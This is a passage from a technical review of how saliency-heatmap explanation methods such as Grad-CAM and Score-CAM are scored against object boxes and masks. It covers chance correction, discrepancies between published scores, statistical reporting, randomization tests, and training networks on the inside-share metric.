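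Whether Grad-CAM appears to locate large objects better than small ones depends on the correction. Computed from the averages, its chance-corrected share rises from 0.07 for small objects to at most 0.24 for large ones. Its share-to-area ratio rises from 3.4 to at most 4.8, and would not rise if the large targets averaged 1,400 pixels or more. For relevance propagation, the chance-corrected share rises but the ratio falls from 33 to at most 15, because a perfect heatmap's ratio also falls, from 38 to 16 or less. Comparisons between objects of different sizes are therefore safer with the chance-corrected share, or with separate averages for small, medium and large objects.

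## Reading and reporting published scores

When Wang and colleagues introduced Score-CAM, they measured an inside share of 63.7%. Later papers tested it with the same network (VGG16) and dataset (the ImageNet validation set) and reported shares from 33.4% to 64.25%.

### Score-CAM in six papers

Two of the later papers propose variants of Score-CAM. *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise before scoring each activation map and averages the results. *IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) builds up a masked image in steps and averages the class score over them. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) compares Score-CAM with its own LIFT-CAM, which takes its weights from approximate Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among contributors. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares Score-CAM with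 a method that measures how far the class score drops without a feature and how much of it remains with that feature alone. The sixth source is the Opti-CAM comparison.

The table gives the published conditions of each test on VGG16.

| Source | Images | Filter | Class explained | Rescaling of the final heatmap | Code | Score-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 500, random | One box, object at most half the image | "Target" class | Not stated | Link to the method's code | 63.7 |
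| Wang, Naidu and colleagues | 2,000, random | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | None given with the test | 40.10 |
| Naidu and colleagues | 2,000, random | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | None given with the test | 43.07 |
| Jung and Oh | 1,000, random | None stated | "Target" class | Minimum subtracted, then divided by the new maximum | None given with the test | 51.14 |
| Xuan and colleagues | All correctly classified images with one box | No size limit stated | Predicted, which is also the true class | Minimum subtracted for their own method, not stated for the others | Official or public code for the older methods | 64.25 |
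| Zhang, Torres and colleagues (poster) | Validation set, number not stated | None stated | Not stated | "Normalizing", no formula | None given with the test | 33.4 |

The random choice of images cannot explain a gap of 20 points. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most about 50 points, and the standard error of a mean over 500 images is at most about 2.2 points.

The size filter makes the gap harder to explain. Leaving out large objects lowers scores, yet the original score, which was calculated with the filter, is higher than four of the five later ones. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' test, a uniform heatmap scored 0.547 on all ImageNet boxes and 0.260 on boxes up to half the image. If the SS-CAM and IS-CAM tests had no filter, all their methods probably scored below a uniform heatmap. Both papers describe their setup as similar to earlier work that includes Score-CAM,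 so they may have used Score-CAM's filter without mentioning it. If not, they probably calculated a slightly different quantity.

Rescaling could explain part of the gap. Score-CAM's published algorithm makes all its weights positive, so if the activation maps also have no negative values, the heatmap can have a faint background that never reaches zero. Subtracting the minimum would remove some of that background and raise Score-CAM's share, but it wouldn't change a Grad-CAM heatmap that already contains zeros. Jung and Oh subtracted the minimum and still got only 51.14%, so rescaling can't explain the whole gap.

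The original Score-CAM paper also leaves some doubt about how to compute the weights, so two teams could both follow it and produce quite different heatmaps. The text recommends using the class score after softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The algorithm listing instead uses the raw output, then applies a softmax across the activation maps. If that softmax is applied to probabilities, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another and the heatmap is close to a plain average of the activation maps, whereas with raw outputs a few maps can dominate.

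Xuan and colleagues report 64.25% for Score-CAM, which is probably close to the original 63.7% by coincidence rather than replication. Their images include large objects, which raise every method's score. Grad-CAM rises from 48.1% in the original test to 57.68% in theirs, and RISE from 36.3% to 58.93%, while Score-CAM hardly changes.

The SS-CAM and IS-CAM papers share two authors and describe almost the same test, but their figures also differ. On all three networks tested, the four older methods score between 2.5 and 3.0 points higher in the IS-CAM paper. Such an even shift suggests that the papers used different images or treated the boxes differently. Another test in both papers, which counts how often masking an image with the heatmap raises the class score, points to a larger difference in procedure. For Score-CAM on VGG16, the figure is 0.60% in the SS-CAM paper and 51.85% in the IS-CAM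 paper.

### The flat heatmap in the Opti-CAM table

The Opti-CAM figure seems to come from a different calculation. Fake-CAM, the almost flat dummy heatmap, should score about the average fraction of the image that the boxes cover. It scores 28.5%, but its localisation error in the same table implies that the boxes must average about 46% of the image. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) defines this error as 1 minus the best intersection over union between the predicted box and an annotated one. Fake-CAM's predicted box is practically the whole image, so its intersection over union is the fraction of the image that the annotated box covers. Its error is 54.0%, which leaves 46% for that fraction.

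A flat heatmap should then have an inside share of at least 46%, and every real method in the table would be worse than chance. The "energy pointing" column is probably not a plain inside share. Torres Figueroa gives a formula for precision that matches the inside share, but none for the energy score. The 28.5% still works as a reference within that table, because the same code presumably produced all the scores, but it should not go into the formula for the chance-corrected share as if it were an area fraction.

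### Whether the lead over Grad-CAM survives

Comparing methods within one paper is safer than comparing them between papers, because the methods then usually share images and code. The next table gives the two methods' energy scores in percent.

| Source | Network | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VGG16 | 63.7 | 48.1 | +15.6 |
| Wang, Naidu and colleagues | VGG16 | 40.10 | 39.95 | +0.15 |
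| | ResNet18 | 40.76 | 40.90 | −0.14 |
| | SqueezeNet | 39.56 | 39.47 | +0.09 |
| Naidu and colleagues | VGG16 | 43.07 | 42.69 | +0.38 |
| | ResNet18 | 43.46 | 43.55 | −0.09 |
| | SqueezeNet | 42.48 | 42.01 | +0.47 |
| Jung and Oh | VGG16 | 51.14 | 47.76 | +3.38 |
| Xuan and colleagues | VGG16 | 64.25 | 57.68 | +6.57 |
| | ResNet50 | 66.72 | 59.84 | +6.88 |
| | Inception-v3 | 65.94 | 66.35 | −0.41 |
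| Zhang, Torres and colleagues | VGG16 | 33.4 | 32.0 | +1.4 |
| | ResNet50 | 32.4 | 33.3 | −0.9 |
| Torres Figueroa | ViT-B | 33.1 | 31.0 | +2.1 |
| | DeiT-B | 32.2 | 30.2 | +2.0 |

Score-CAM is ahead on VGG16 in all six tests, but its lead in every later test is much smaller than the original 15.6 points. On ResNet50, the better method differs between two papers. The evidence supports a modest advantage for Score-CAM on VGG16, but not a general advantage on other convolutional networks.

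*Shap-CAM* (2022) is not an independent seventh test on VGG16, because its figures for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM match the SS-CAM paper's to two decimal places on both VGG16 and ResNet18. Two separate random draws of 2,000 images would not produce six identical numbers, so the Shap-CAM researchers must have either reused the images and code or copied the results. If they copied the results, Shap-CAM's 40.45% and Score-CAM's 40.10% probably come from different images, and the 0.35-point difference is very weak evidence that Shap-CAM is better. The comparison also leaves out SS-CAM, whose 41.55% on ResNet18 is higher than Shap-CAM's 41.28%.

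Poppi (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* that nobody can fully replicate a test on randomly selected data. Publishing the list of file names would solve this.

Inconsistent evaluation procedures can also make methods appear to improve. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, 2020) examined a related task, in which a network learns to find objects from class labels alone. Published accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe attributes part of the apparent improvement to researchers choosing the heatmap threshold in different ways.

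Even the name of a score can mislead. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) reports mean intersection over union under the name "the pointing game."

### Averaging over images

One set of heatmaps can produce several different average scores. Suppose the set covers four photographs of dogs and one of a boat, and the network misclassifies the fourth dog.

| Image | Correctly classified | Relevance inside | Total relevance | Inside share |
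|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | yes | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Dog 2 | yes | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Dog 3 | yes | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Dog 4 | no | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Boat | yes | 120 | 600 | 0.20 |

The mean of the five shares is 0.52. Dividing the summed inside relevance by the summed total gives 360/1,000 = 0.36, which is lower because the boat's heatmap has the largest total. Using only correctly classified images gives 0.575. Averaging within each class first gives 0.60 for dogs and 0.20 for boats, and the mean of those two is 0.40.

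The mean of the per-image shares is the best default. A mean over classes is useful when a few classes dominate the dataset. The two means are equal on the full ImageNet validation set, since every class has 50 images, but they can differ after filtering.

Testing only correctly classified images is reasonable when the aim is to explain successful predictions, but each network is then scored on its own set of images. In the comparison by Xuan and colleagues, a difference between the VGG16 and ResNet50 columns may come partly from images that only one of the networks classified correctly. To compare networks, an evaluator can use the images that all of them classified correctly and report how many remain.

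### Standard deviations and paired differences

In the SS-CAM paper, the better of the method's two versions scores 0.17 points higher than Score-CAM on VGG16. In the IS-CAM paper, IS-CAM scores 0.10 points higher than Score-CAM, and all six methods in the same column of results are within 0.71 points of each other. Neither paper gives a standard deviation or an interval for these scores.

Suppose the shares have a standard deviation of 25 points from image to image, which is plausible for this score. With 2,000 images, the standard error of each mean is 25/√2,000 = 0.56 points, and a 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either way. Each method's interval would then include every other method's mean.

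A small difference between two methods' mean shares can be real even when each mean has a large standard error. Most of the variation comes from the images, some of which are easy for every method. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between the methods on each image, removes that variation. Suppose method A has shares of 0.22, 0.41, 0.63, 0.81 and 0.93 on five images, and method B has 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. A's mean is higher by 0.02, which is small compared with each mean's standard error of about 0.13. But A is ahead on every image, by between 0.01 and 0.03, and the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.0045.

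With $d_i$ for the difference between two methods on image $i$, and $s_d$ for the standard deviation of these differences over $n$ images,

$$\text{standard error of the mean difference} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

IS-CAM's lead of 0.10 points is at least twice its standard error only if $s_d$ is no more than 2.2 points. This is possible because IS-CAM and Score-CAM combine the same activation maps with different weights, but readers can't check it without the per-image scores.

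The SS-CAM results are another reason for caution. In the SS-CAM paper, one version of the method had the highest score of all the methods on VGG16, while the other version, which adds noise to the masked image, had the lowest. SS-CAM also had the lowest score on VGG16 in the later IS-CAM paper, but Naidu and colleagues do not say which version they used. Its position relative to Grad-CAM looks more like that of the version that adds noise to the masked image.

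A bootstrap is a convenient way to get an interval. The evaluator draws *n* images at random with replacement, computes the mean difference, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If an image has several heatmaps, for example one per detected object, they should stay together in each draw because they aren't independent. The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of images, and retraining the network may change the scores by more.

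### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) notes that many studies still compare heatmaps with the objects by eye, often alongside numerical scores. Test sets can also be small. *Extremal Contours*, for example, uses 100 images per collection. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean over 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way.

Cedro and Chlebus tested their differences for significance. *Playing the network backward* also does this, using McNemar's test, a paired test for hits and misses, to compare its pointing scores with those of the best existing method. The test ignores images on which both methods hit or both miss. If method A alone hits on 30 images and method B alone on 15, the statistic is (30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5.0. The probability of a statistic at least this large is about 0.025 if the methods are equally good.

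The same paper reports how ties and resolution affect the pointing game. Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied highest pixels lies in the mask. LIME and KernelSHAP, which give one value to each patch of similar pixels, lost most of their advantage when the researchers drew one of the tied pixels at random. Averaging every heatmap over cells of 16 by 16 pixels brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Publishing these alternative scores beside the main one lets readers see how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule.

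For object detectors, *Explaining What Machines See* specifies an average over categories for the pointing game but gives no averaging rule for the energy score. Averaging over detections can give a crowded street with 20 detections 20 times the weight of a portrait with one. A paper should also state whether it scores the heatmap with the annotated box or the predicted box. Missed objects have no detection to explain, so a detector that finds only easy objects may get a higher average.

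### What to report

A uniform heatmap and a centred blob make good baselines for both kinds of model. The gaze-prediction study *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example of the blob baseline. It scores a Gaussian map centred on the image, with a width of a quarter of the image, and subtracts that score from each heatmap's score. If that width is the standard deviation, the blob puts 51% of its energy in a central box half as wide and half as high as the image, where a uniform heatmap puts 25%. If the same box is in a corner, the blob and the uniform heatmap both score 25%.

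For someone else to reproduce a score, the report must state:

- the network, the source of its weights, the input size and any cropping
- the file names of the images, every filter, and the number of images left after each one
- whether the heatmap explains the true or the predicted class, and whether misclassified images count (for detectors, which detections the test includes and how they match the annotated objects)
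- the explanation method's layer, settings and random seed
- each step in preparing the heatmap, in order, with the formula for any rescaling, and the number and treatment of empty heatmaps
- the type of annotation, how the code resizes it, whether it has a margin, and how it combines several objects
- the formula for the score, and the tie rule for pointing and rank scores
- the order of averaging over pixels, images and classes
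- the scores of a uniform heatmap and a centred blob on the same images, with the blob's width
- the standard deviation across images, and an interval for the paired difference between the methods
- a link to the exact version of the evaluation code and a file with the score of every image

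## Deciding what a high or low score means

A heatmap with an inside share of 0.1 may misrepresent what the model used, or it may accurately show that the model used the background.

Integrated gradients can produce the first kind of low score. The method multiplies each pixel's gradients by the difference between that pixel and the matching pixel in a baseline image, so with a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets a relevance of zero. If a network recognises a black dog by its coat, the heatmap leaves out the coat and may put most of its relevance on the grass. In examples from Wang, Fredrikson and Datta with black and white dogs, the background received more relevance when the baseline matched the dog's colour, and the dog received more when the baseline had the opposite colour.

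Domeniconi and colleagues give an example of the second kind. Suppose a network is trained to detect tumours from X-rays, and every scan with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network will learn to look for the cross. A heatmap that highlights only the cross has an inside share of 0 for the tumour, but it is correct, and it shows that the network is useless on scans without crosses.

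A correct heatmap's score equals the fraction of the model's evidence that lies on the object, which may be well below 1. If that fraction is 0.6, a heatmap that scores 0.6 can be correct, while one that scores 0.9 is wrong but ranks higher. A higher score suggests a better heatmap only when the scores are below the true fraction, which is usually unknown.

### High scores that owe nothing to the model

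The formula for the inside share uses the heatmap and the annotation but not the model. Someone could run a separate object detector on the photograph, fill its predicted box with ones and present it as a classifier's heatmap. If the box matches the annotation, the inside share and the relevance rank accuracy are both 1, even though the classifier was never used. A blob in the centre of the image also locates the object without the classifier, but less accurately. Multiplying a real heatmap by such a blob would raise the heatmap's score on most photographs.

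Changing the model can also raise the score, even if the explanation method stays the same. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny changes made to an image to fool a network. They left out images whose boxes covered 80% or more of the picture.

| Method | Inside share, standard network | Inside share, robust network |
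|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from a nearby, differently classified image | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All eight methods tested scored higher on the robust network, by 0.07 to 0.20. SmoothGrad ranked first on the standard network but sixth on the robust one.

One explanation for the rise is that robust networks rely less on faint patterns that people cannot see, and more on visible parts of the object. In that case, the heatmaps reflect a change in the model. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta favour the explanation that gradients describe a robust network's decisions more accurately than a standard network's. On the standard network, they found that images tended to have higher inside shares when their gradients were closer to those at the nearby decision boundary, where the network's classification changes.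 The correlation was 0.46, which supports their account but explains only about a fifth of the variation between images. The two explanations are compatible, and the inside share cannot distinguish between them.

### What must be known about the model

To rank explanation methods by their scores, an evaluator needs to know, independently of the heatmaps, which pixels could have affected the model's answer. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't establish this, because if a species of bird appears only in front of trees in both the training and test images, a network can identify the bird correctly by recognising the trees.

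One solution is to rewire the network so that some pixels cannot affect the output, as Rao and colleagues did in DiFull. Another is to build the images so that the background is uninformative. Domeniconi and colleagues placed six kinds of geometric shape at random positions on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. The four networks trained on these images reached about 99% accuracy, which would have been impossible without using the shapes.

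The mask does not show how much of a shape the network used, so a heatmap may be correct even if it has gaps inside the mask. The inside share ignores such gaps, but the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask, which Domeniconi and colleagues measured, penalises them. A heatmap that evenly covers a quarter of the mask and nothing else has an inside share of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.5.

### Testing the assumption with colour questions

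Arras and colleagues tested whether the network in their benchmark relied on the object each question asked about. The network could judge an object's size by comparing it with its neighbours, or its shape from the shadow, but it could see the colour only on the object. If the network used the surroundings for the other questions, correct heatmaps should have a clearly higher share of their energy inside the object on colour questions.

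| Method | Relevance mass accuracy, all simple questions | Relevance mass accuracy, colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Relevance propagation gains only 0.02, and the scores of some other methods fall. Arras and colleagues concluded that the network focuses mainly on the target object regardless of the question, so the object's mask is a fair standard.

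The argument is partly circular, because it uses heatmaps to establish what the network does and then judges the heatmaps by that. A method that always highlighted the target, regardless of how the network reached its answer, would also show no change. The result is still useful, because a large rise would have been hard to reconcile with the assumption. Colour questions are also an imperfect test, because the network has to find the object in question, such as "the tiny cyan sphere", before it can answer, and the other objects may affect that search.

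When Arras and colleagues scored only the questions that the network answered with a probability above 0.99999, the mean score for relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90, and its standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.09. They suggest that when the network is less certain, its answer may depend on several candidate objects, which would spread the relevance over them. Some of the relevance outside the target may therefore be correct, so a low score on one difficult image is weak evidence against the explanation method.

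### The conflict with randomization tests

Randomization tests alter the model and need no annotation. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also retrained the network on shuffled labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in either case, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. A method that only traces the edges in the image would fail these tests, however convincing its heatmaps look.

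The results that Arras and colleagues report from these tests are almost the reverse of their own.

| Method | Randomization tests | Mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI | Rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | pass | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomization tests are too far removed from the prediction. The tests measure how a heatmap responds to damage to the network, which may introduce artefacts, whereas CLEVR-XAI tests heatmaps of the intact network on the kind of image it was trained on. But a good location score is not reassuring if the method would have produced much the same heatmap for an untrained network.

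The CLEVR-XAI scores are evidence against that last possibility. Guided backpropagation puts 72% of its relevance on objects. If it divided this relevance among the objects by area, regardless of the question, the target would receive about 0.72 × 428/2,654 = 0.12, given the average mask sizes. The target actually receives 0.58. An untrained network cannot identify which object the question refers to, so these heatmaps must depend on what the network learned.

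The type of network may explain why guided backpropagation did so much worse in the randomization tests. Arras and colleagues point out that an ordinary image classifier detects all the important features in a picture and separates the classes only at the end, so its heatmaps can look similar for different classes. In their network, the question affects the processing much earlier. The same method could therefore produce heatmaps that barely change with the class in an ordinary classifier but match the question well in their network.

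Grad-CAM's results are easier to reconcile. Passing a randomization test shows that a heatmap responds to the model's weights, which a good explanation must do, but the heatmap can still be in the wrong place or too coarse to fit the object.

An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of test by randomising the weights and recomputing the inside share with the same images and annotations. If the share only drops from 0.70 to 0.65, most of the original score came from the image or the method. If it falls to the level of a uniform heatmap, the original score depended on the trained network.

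### A marker outside the box

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* describes an experiment that deliberately places the useful evidence outside the box. The researchers added a small square to photographs of seven kinds of object, including dogs, buses and sofas, just beyond the upper right corner of the object's box. These marked images made up about 70% of the training set and had normal labels. The other 30% showed the same kinds of object without the square or labels, so the detector, DETR, learned to treat those objects as background.

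The detector came to depend on the square. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 83.41 on test images with the square and 34.73 on the original images without it. A correct heatmap should therefore highlight both the object and the square, which lowers the share of its energy inside the object's box or mask.

The researchers scored this detector's heatmaps with insertion and deletion tests and did not compute the inside share. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of relevance, and a high score means the detection returns quickly. Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and a low score means the detection disappears quickly. The table gives the averages over the seven classes, with 50 detections per class.

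| Method | What the heatmaps mostly highlight | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | the square | 0.686 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM++ | the square | 0.713 | 0.019 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | almost the whole box | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| VX-CODE (the paper's method) | the object and the square | 0.867 | 0.036 |

D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ do best on deletion because removing the square is enough to destroy the detection, but they do worse on insertion because the square is not enough to restore it.

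The inside share would probably rank these heatmaps misleadingly. A heatmap that shows only the object scores 1, even though it doesn't show the detector's dependence on the square. One that divides its relevance equally between the object and the square scores 0.5, and one that shows only the square scores 0. An evaluator who knows about the square can correct this by adding it to the annotation, but in an ordinary dataset nobody knows which regions to add.

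The experiment shows that the detector uses both cues, but not how much of the relevance each should receive, so it does not establish the correct share.

### Inside share and faithfulness tests

Insertion and deletion are often called faithfulness tests because they check the heatmap against the model's behaviour, not an annotation. If the inside share measured the same quality, methods that score well on it should also score well on these tests. The same paper reports both kinds of score for detections by an ordinary DETR on COCO.

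| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game, box | Inside share, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.721 | 0.320 |
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.889 | 0.130 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.794 | 0.154 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.150 | 0.602 | 0.315 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.595 | 0.225 | 0.618 | 0.314 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.194 |

D-RISE ranks second of the six methods on both faithfulness tests, insertion and deletion, but last on inside share. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores order the methods identically and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For these averages, the inside share has a rank correlation of 0.09 with insertion and 0.26 with deletion, counting low deletion values as good. The pointing game correlates much more strongly with both tests, at 0.71 and 0.77.

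Six methods are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the samples differ slightly because the two location scores use only detections that closely match an annotated box. A plausible reason for the pattern is that insertion, deletion and the pointing game all depend on the order of the pixels, so D-RISE's constant background does not affect them, while it greatly lowers the inside share. Adding VX-CODE raises the correlation with insertion to 0.43, but VX-CODE builds its heatmaps by choosing the patches that do best on these tests, so its results are little evidence of whether the tests agree.

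VX-CODE's scores show that two heatmaps can differ in inside share because they measure different things. One version finds a few patches that are enough to produce the detection, and has a box share of 0.520. The other finds the patches whose removal destroys the detection, and has a share of 0.644. For a surfboard, the first version highlighted the board and the sea around it, while the second highlighted only the board. Both heatmaps can be correct, since the sea may help the detector when little of the board is visible and be unnecessary when the whole board is.

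When the inside share disagrees with a faithfulness test, the test may be wrong, since some of these tests are unreliable. Domeniconi and colleagues tried several on a heatmap that was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. Average Drop, which measures how much the class score falls when the heatmap is used to dim the image, scored it about as well as real explanations. They then applied ten explanation methods to their synthetic shapes and compared each test's scores with how closely the heatmaps matched the true masks. Average Drop had the weakest correlation. ROAD, which removes pixels in both orders and fills the gaps with values blended from their surroundings, did better. The study did not include the inside share, but it suggests that disagreement with Average Drop is little reason to distrust a heatmap.

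### Training a model to raise its inside share

The inside share can also serve as a training target. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* adds it to the loss, the quantity that a network minimises during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda \, s$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, *s* is the inside share of the positive relevance, and λ sets how much the share counts. The training code picks a class at random from those in the image and uses the union of all that class's boxes as the annotation. The heatmap must be a smooth function of the network's weights, which rules out methods such as RISE.

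For a heatmap with total *T* and share *s* inside the box, raising an inside pixel by a small amount raises *s* by (1 − *s*)/*T* times that amount, and raising an outside pixel lowers *s* by *s*/*T* times that amount. The loss therefore pushes up all the pixels in the box equally and pushes down all those outside, so the network can concentrate the heatmap on the object and leave it low over the background in the box's corners.

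The main alternative in the paper, the L1 loss, scales the heatmap to a maximum of 1 and takes its average difference from the box mask. The loss is smallest when the heatmap fills the whole box evenly.

The researchers fine-tuned networks on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014. Training on the inside share gave the best balance between inside share and classification, and the L1 loss gave the best balance between intersection over union and classification, so each loss did best on the measure it most resembles. Object masks also showed that more of the relevance inside the boxes fell on the object after training on the inside share than after training with L1.

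On PASCAL VOC, the highest inside shares came from B-cos networks, which are designed so that their output is a sum of contributions from the pixels. One reached 71.7%, with a classification F1 score of 79.4%. The best inside share for a standard ResNet-50 with input-level heatmaps was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%.

Classification usually became slightly worse as the inside share rose, although some networks improved on both. One gained 7.2 points of inside share and 1.4 points of F1. A loss of accuracy is understandable on these datasets because the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs, so a network that stops using the road to recognise cars loses a useful clue.

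### Few boxes and loose boxes

The training needs few annotations. With boxes for only 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 photographs), the inside share rose by up to 23.0 points, intersection over union rose by only 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 0.3 points. The researchers increased λ a hundredfold to make up for the missing boxes. With boxes for 10% of the images, the results were close to those with boxes for all of them.

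They also enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, and tested the networks with the original boxes. Training on the inside share worked almost as well with the enlarged boxes, while the L1 results became markedly worse. With a loose box, the inside share only stops penalising energy in the extra strip of background, but the L1 loss trains the network to fill that strip. If the 50% enlargement applies to both width and height, the box has 2.25 times its original area, so more than half of the area the network is trained to fill under the L1 loss lies outside the original box.

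Loose boxes are therefore acceptable for training on the inside share, but measuring it still requires tight ones.

### Why a trained score is no longer independent evidence

A high inside share is some evidence that a network uses the object, unless the network was trained to increase that share. In that case, a high value shows mainly that the training succeeded, because the network can raise the share either by relying less on the background or by changing the heatmap while still using the background.

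Suppose a network's score for "husky" is the evidence from the dog plus 5 × min(*w*, 1), where *w* is the amount of snow. In a photograph with *w* = 3, a little more or less snow doesn't change the score, so the gradient for the snow is zero. The gradient heatmap is therefore entirely on the dog, and its inside share is 1. Yet removing all the snow would lower the score by 5. Training that penalises gradients in the background could produce such a network, and measuring the inside share on new photographs would not reveal its reliance on snow.

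Better evidence comes from a test that does not use the heatmap. The same researchers trained networks on Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images. In the training images, every landbird appears on a land background and every waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Only 1% of the training images had boxes. In a second task, the researchers trained the networks to classify the background and to put their relevance outside the bird's box. The table gives the accuracy of the B-cos networks in percent.

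| Training | Bird task, waterbirds on land | Bird task, all images | Background task, waterbirds on land | Background task, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| With the inside (or outside) share | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| With the L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The 12.7-point gain on waterbirds on land is good evidence that training on the first task changed what the network used, because the new backgrounds would have misled a network that still relied on background. Its accuracy on these images was still only 56.1%, a little better than guessing between two kinds of bird.

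The meaning of a score depends heavily on the task. The background task uses the same photographs and boxes, but there a high share inside the bird's box is a sign that the network is using the wrong evidence.

The gains did not extend to every network. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 53.7% to 47.9% after training through its input-level heatmaps, but rose to 60.7% after training through the last layer's heatmaps. Accuracy varies by several points between runs, so the fall may be partly chance, but an evaluator cannot assume that this kind of training makes a network more reliable.

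Comparing explanation methods on a network trained this way is also unfair, because the training favours the method that supplied the heatmaps. Scoring a different kind of heatmap gives a partial check. In one study, training on heatmaps from a middle layer of a B-cos network also improved the heatmaps at the input, but both sets came from the same explanation method, so they could share its errors.

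### Following up a surprising score

The annotation is the first thing to check because it is the easiest. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found many ImageNet boxes that missed relevant objects or were much too large. Looking at the twenty images with the lowest scores will often reveal such errors. It may also reveal relevance in the same unexpected place in many images, such as on a hospital's label in the corner of its scans.

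Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the original image, and the heatmap has a low inside share. The evaluator next changes the image to see how that probability changes. They replace the background and keep the object, then replace the object and keep the background.

| Probability with only the object kept | Probability with only the background kept | What the low share probably means |
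|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.05 | The heatmap is wrong |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | The model relies on the background, and the heatmap may be right |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | The model needs both, as in the marker experiment |
| 0.93 | 0.90 | Either is enough, so a heatmap could reasonably show one or both |

This would help explain results like the near-chance scores of accurate chest X-ray classifiers, where the scores alone don't show whether the heatmaps are poor or the networks use evidence outside the box or mask.

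The method of replacement matters because, as Rao and colleagues warn, a patch filled with zeros can still affect the output through its shape and position. For example, a dog blacked out along its outline still looks like a dog. It is safer to fill the object's whole box, take new backgrounds from other photographs, and repeat the test with a second kind of filling. If the result changes with the filling, the model may be reacting to the edit. In the object-detector study, filling with zeros and filling with blurred pixels gave nearly identical insertion and deletion curves, but this may not hold for other models.

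An evaluator should check a surprisingly high score by pasting the object into a corner, moving the annotation with it, and computing a new heatmap. If the model still recognises the object, the relevance should move with it, whereas a heatmap that is just a blob in the centre of the image will stay there and lose most of its score. This test does not expose a heatmap that comes from a separate object detector, because the detector will also find the object in its new position. The evaluator has to keep the image the same and randomise the model's weights to expose such a heatmap. VX-CODE's heatmaps passed this second test on 100 detections by DETR. The rank correlation between the pixel values before and after randomisation was −0.03 for the version that inserts patches and −0.01 for the version that deletes them, so the order of the pixels depended almost entirely on the trained weights.
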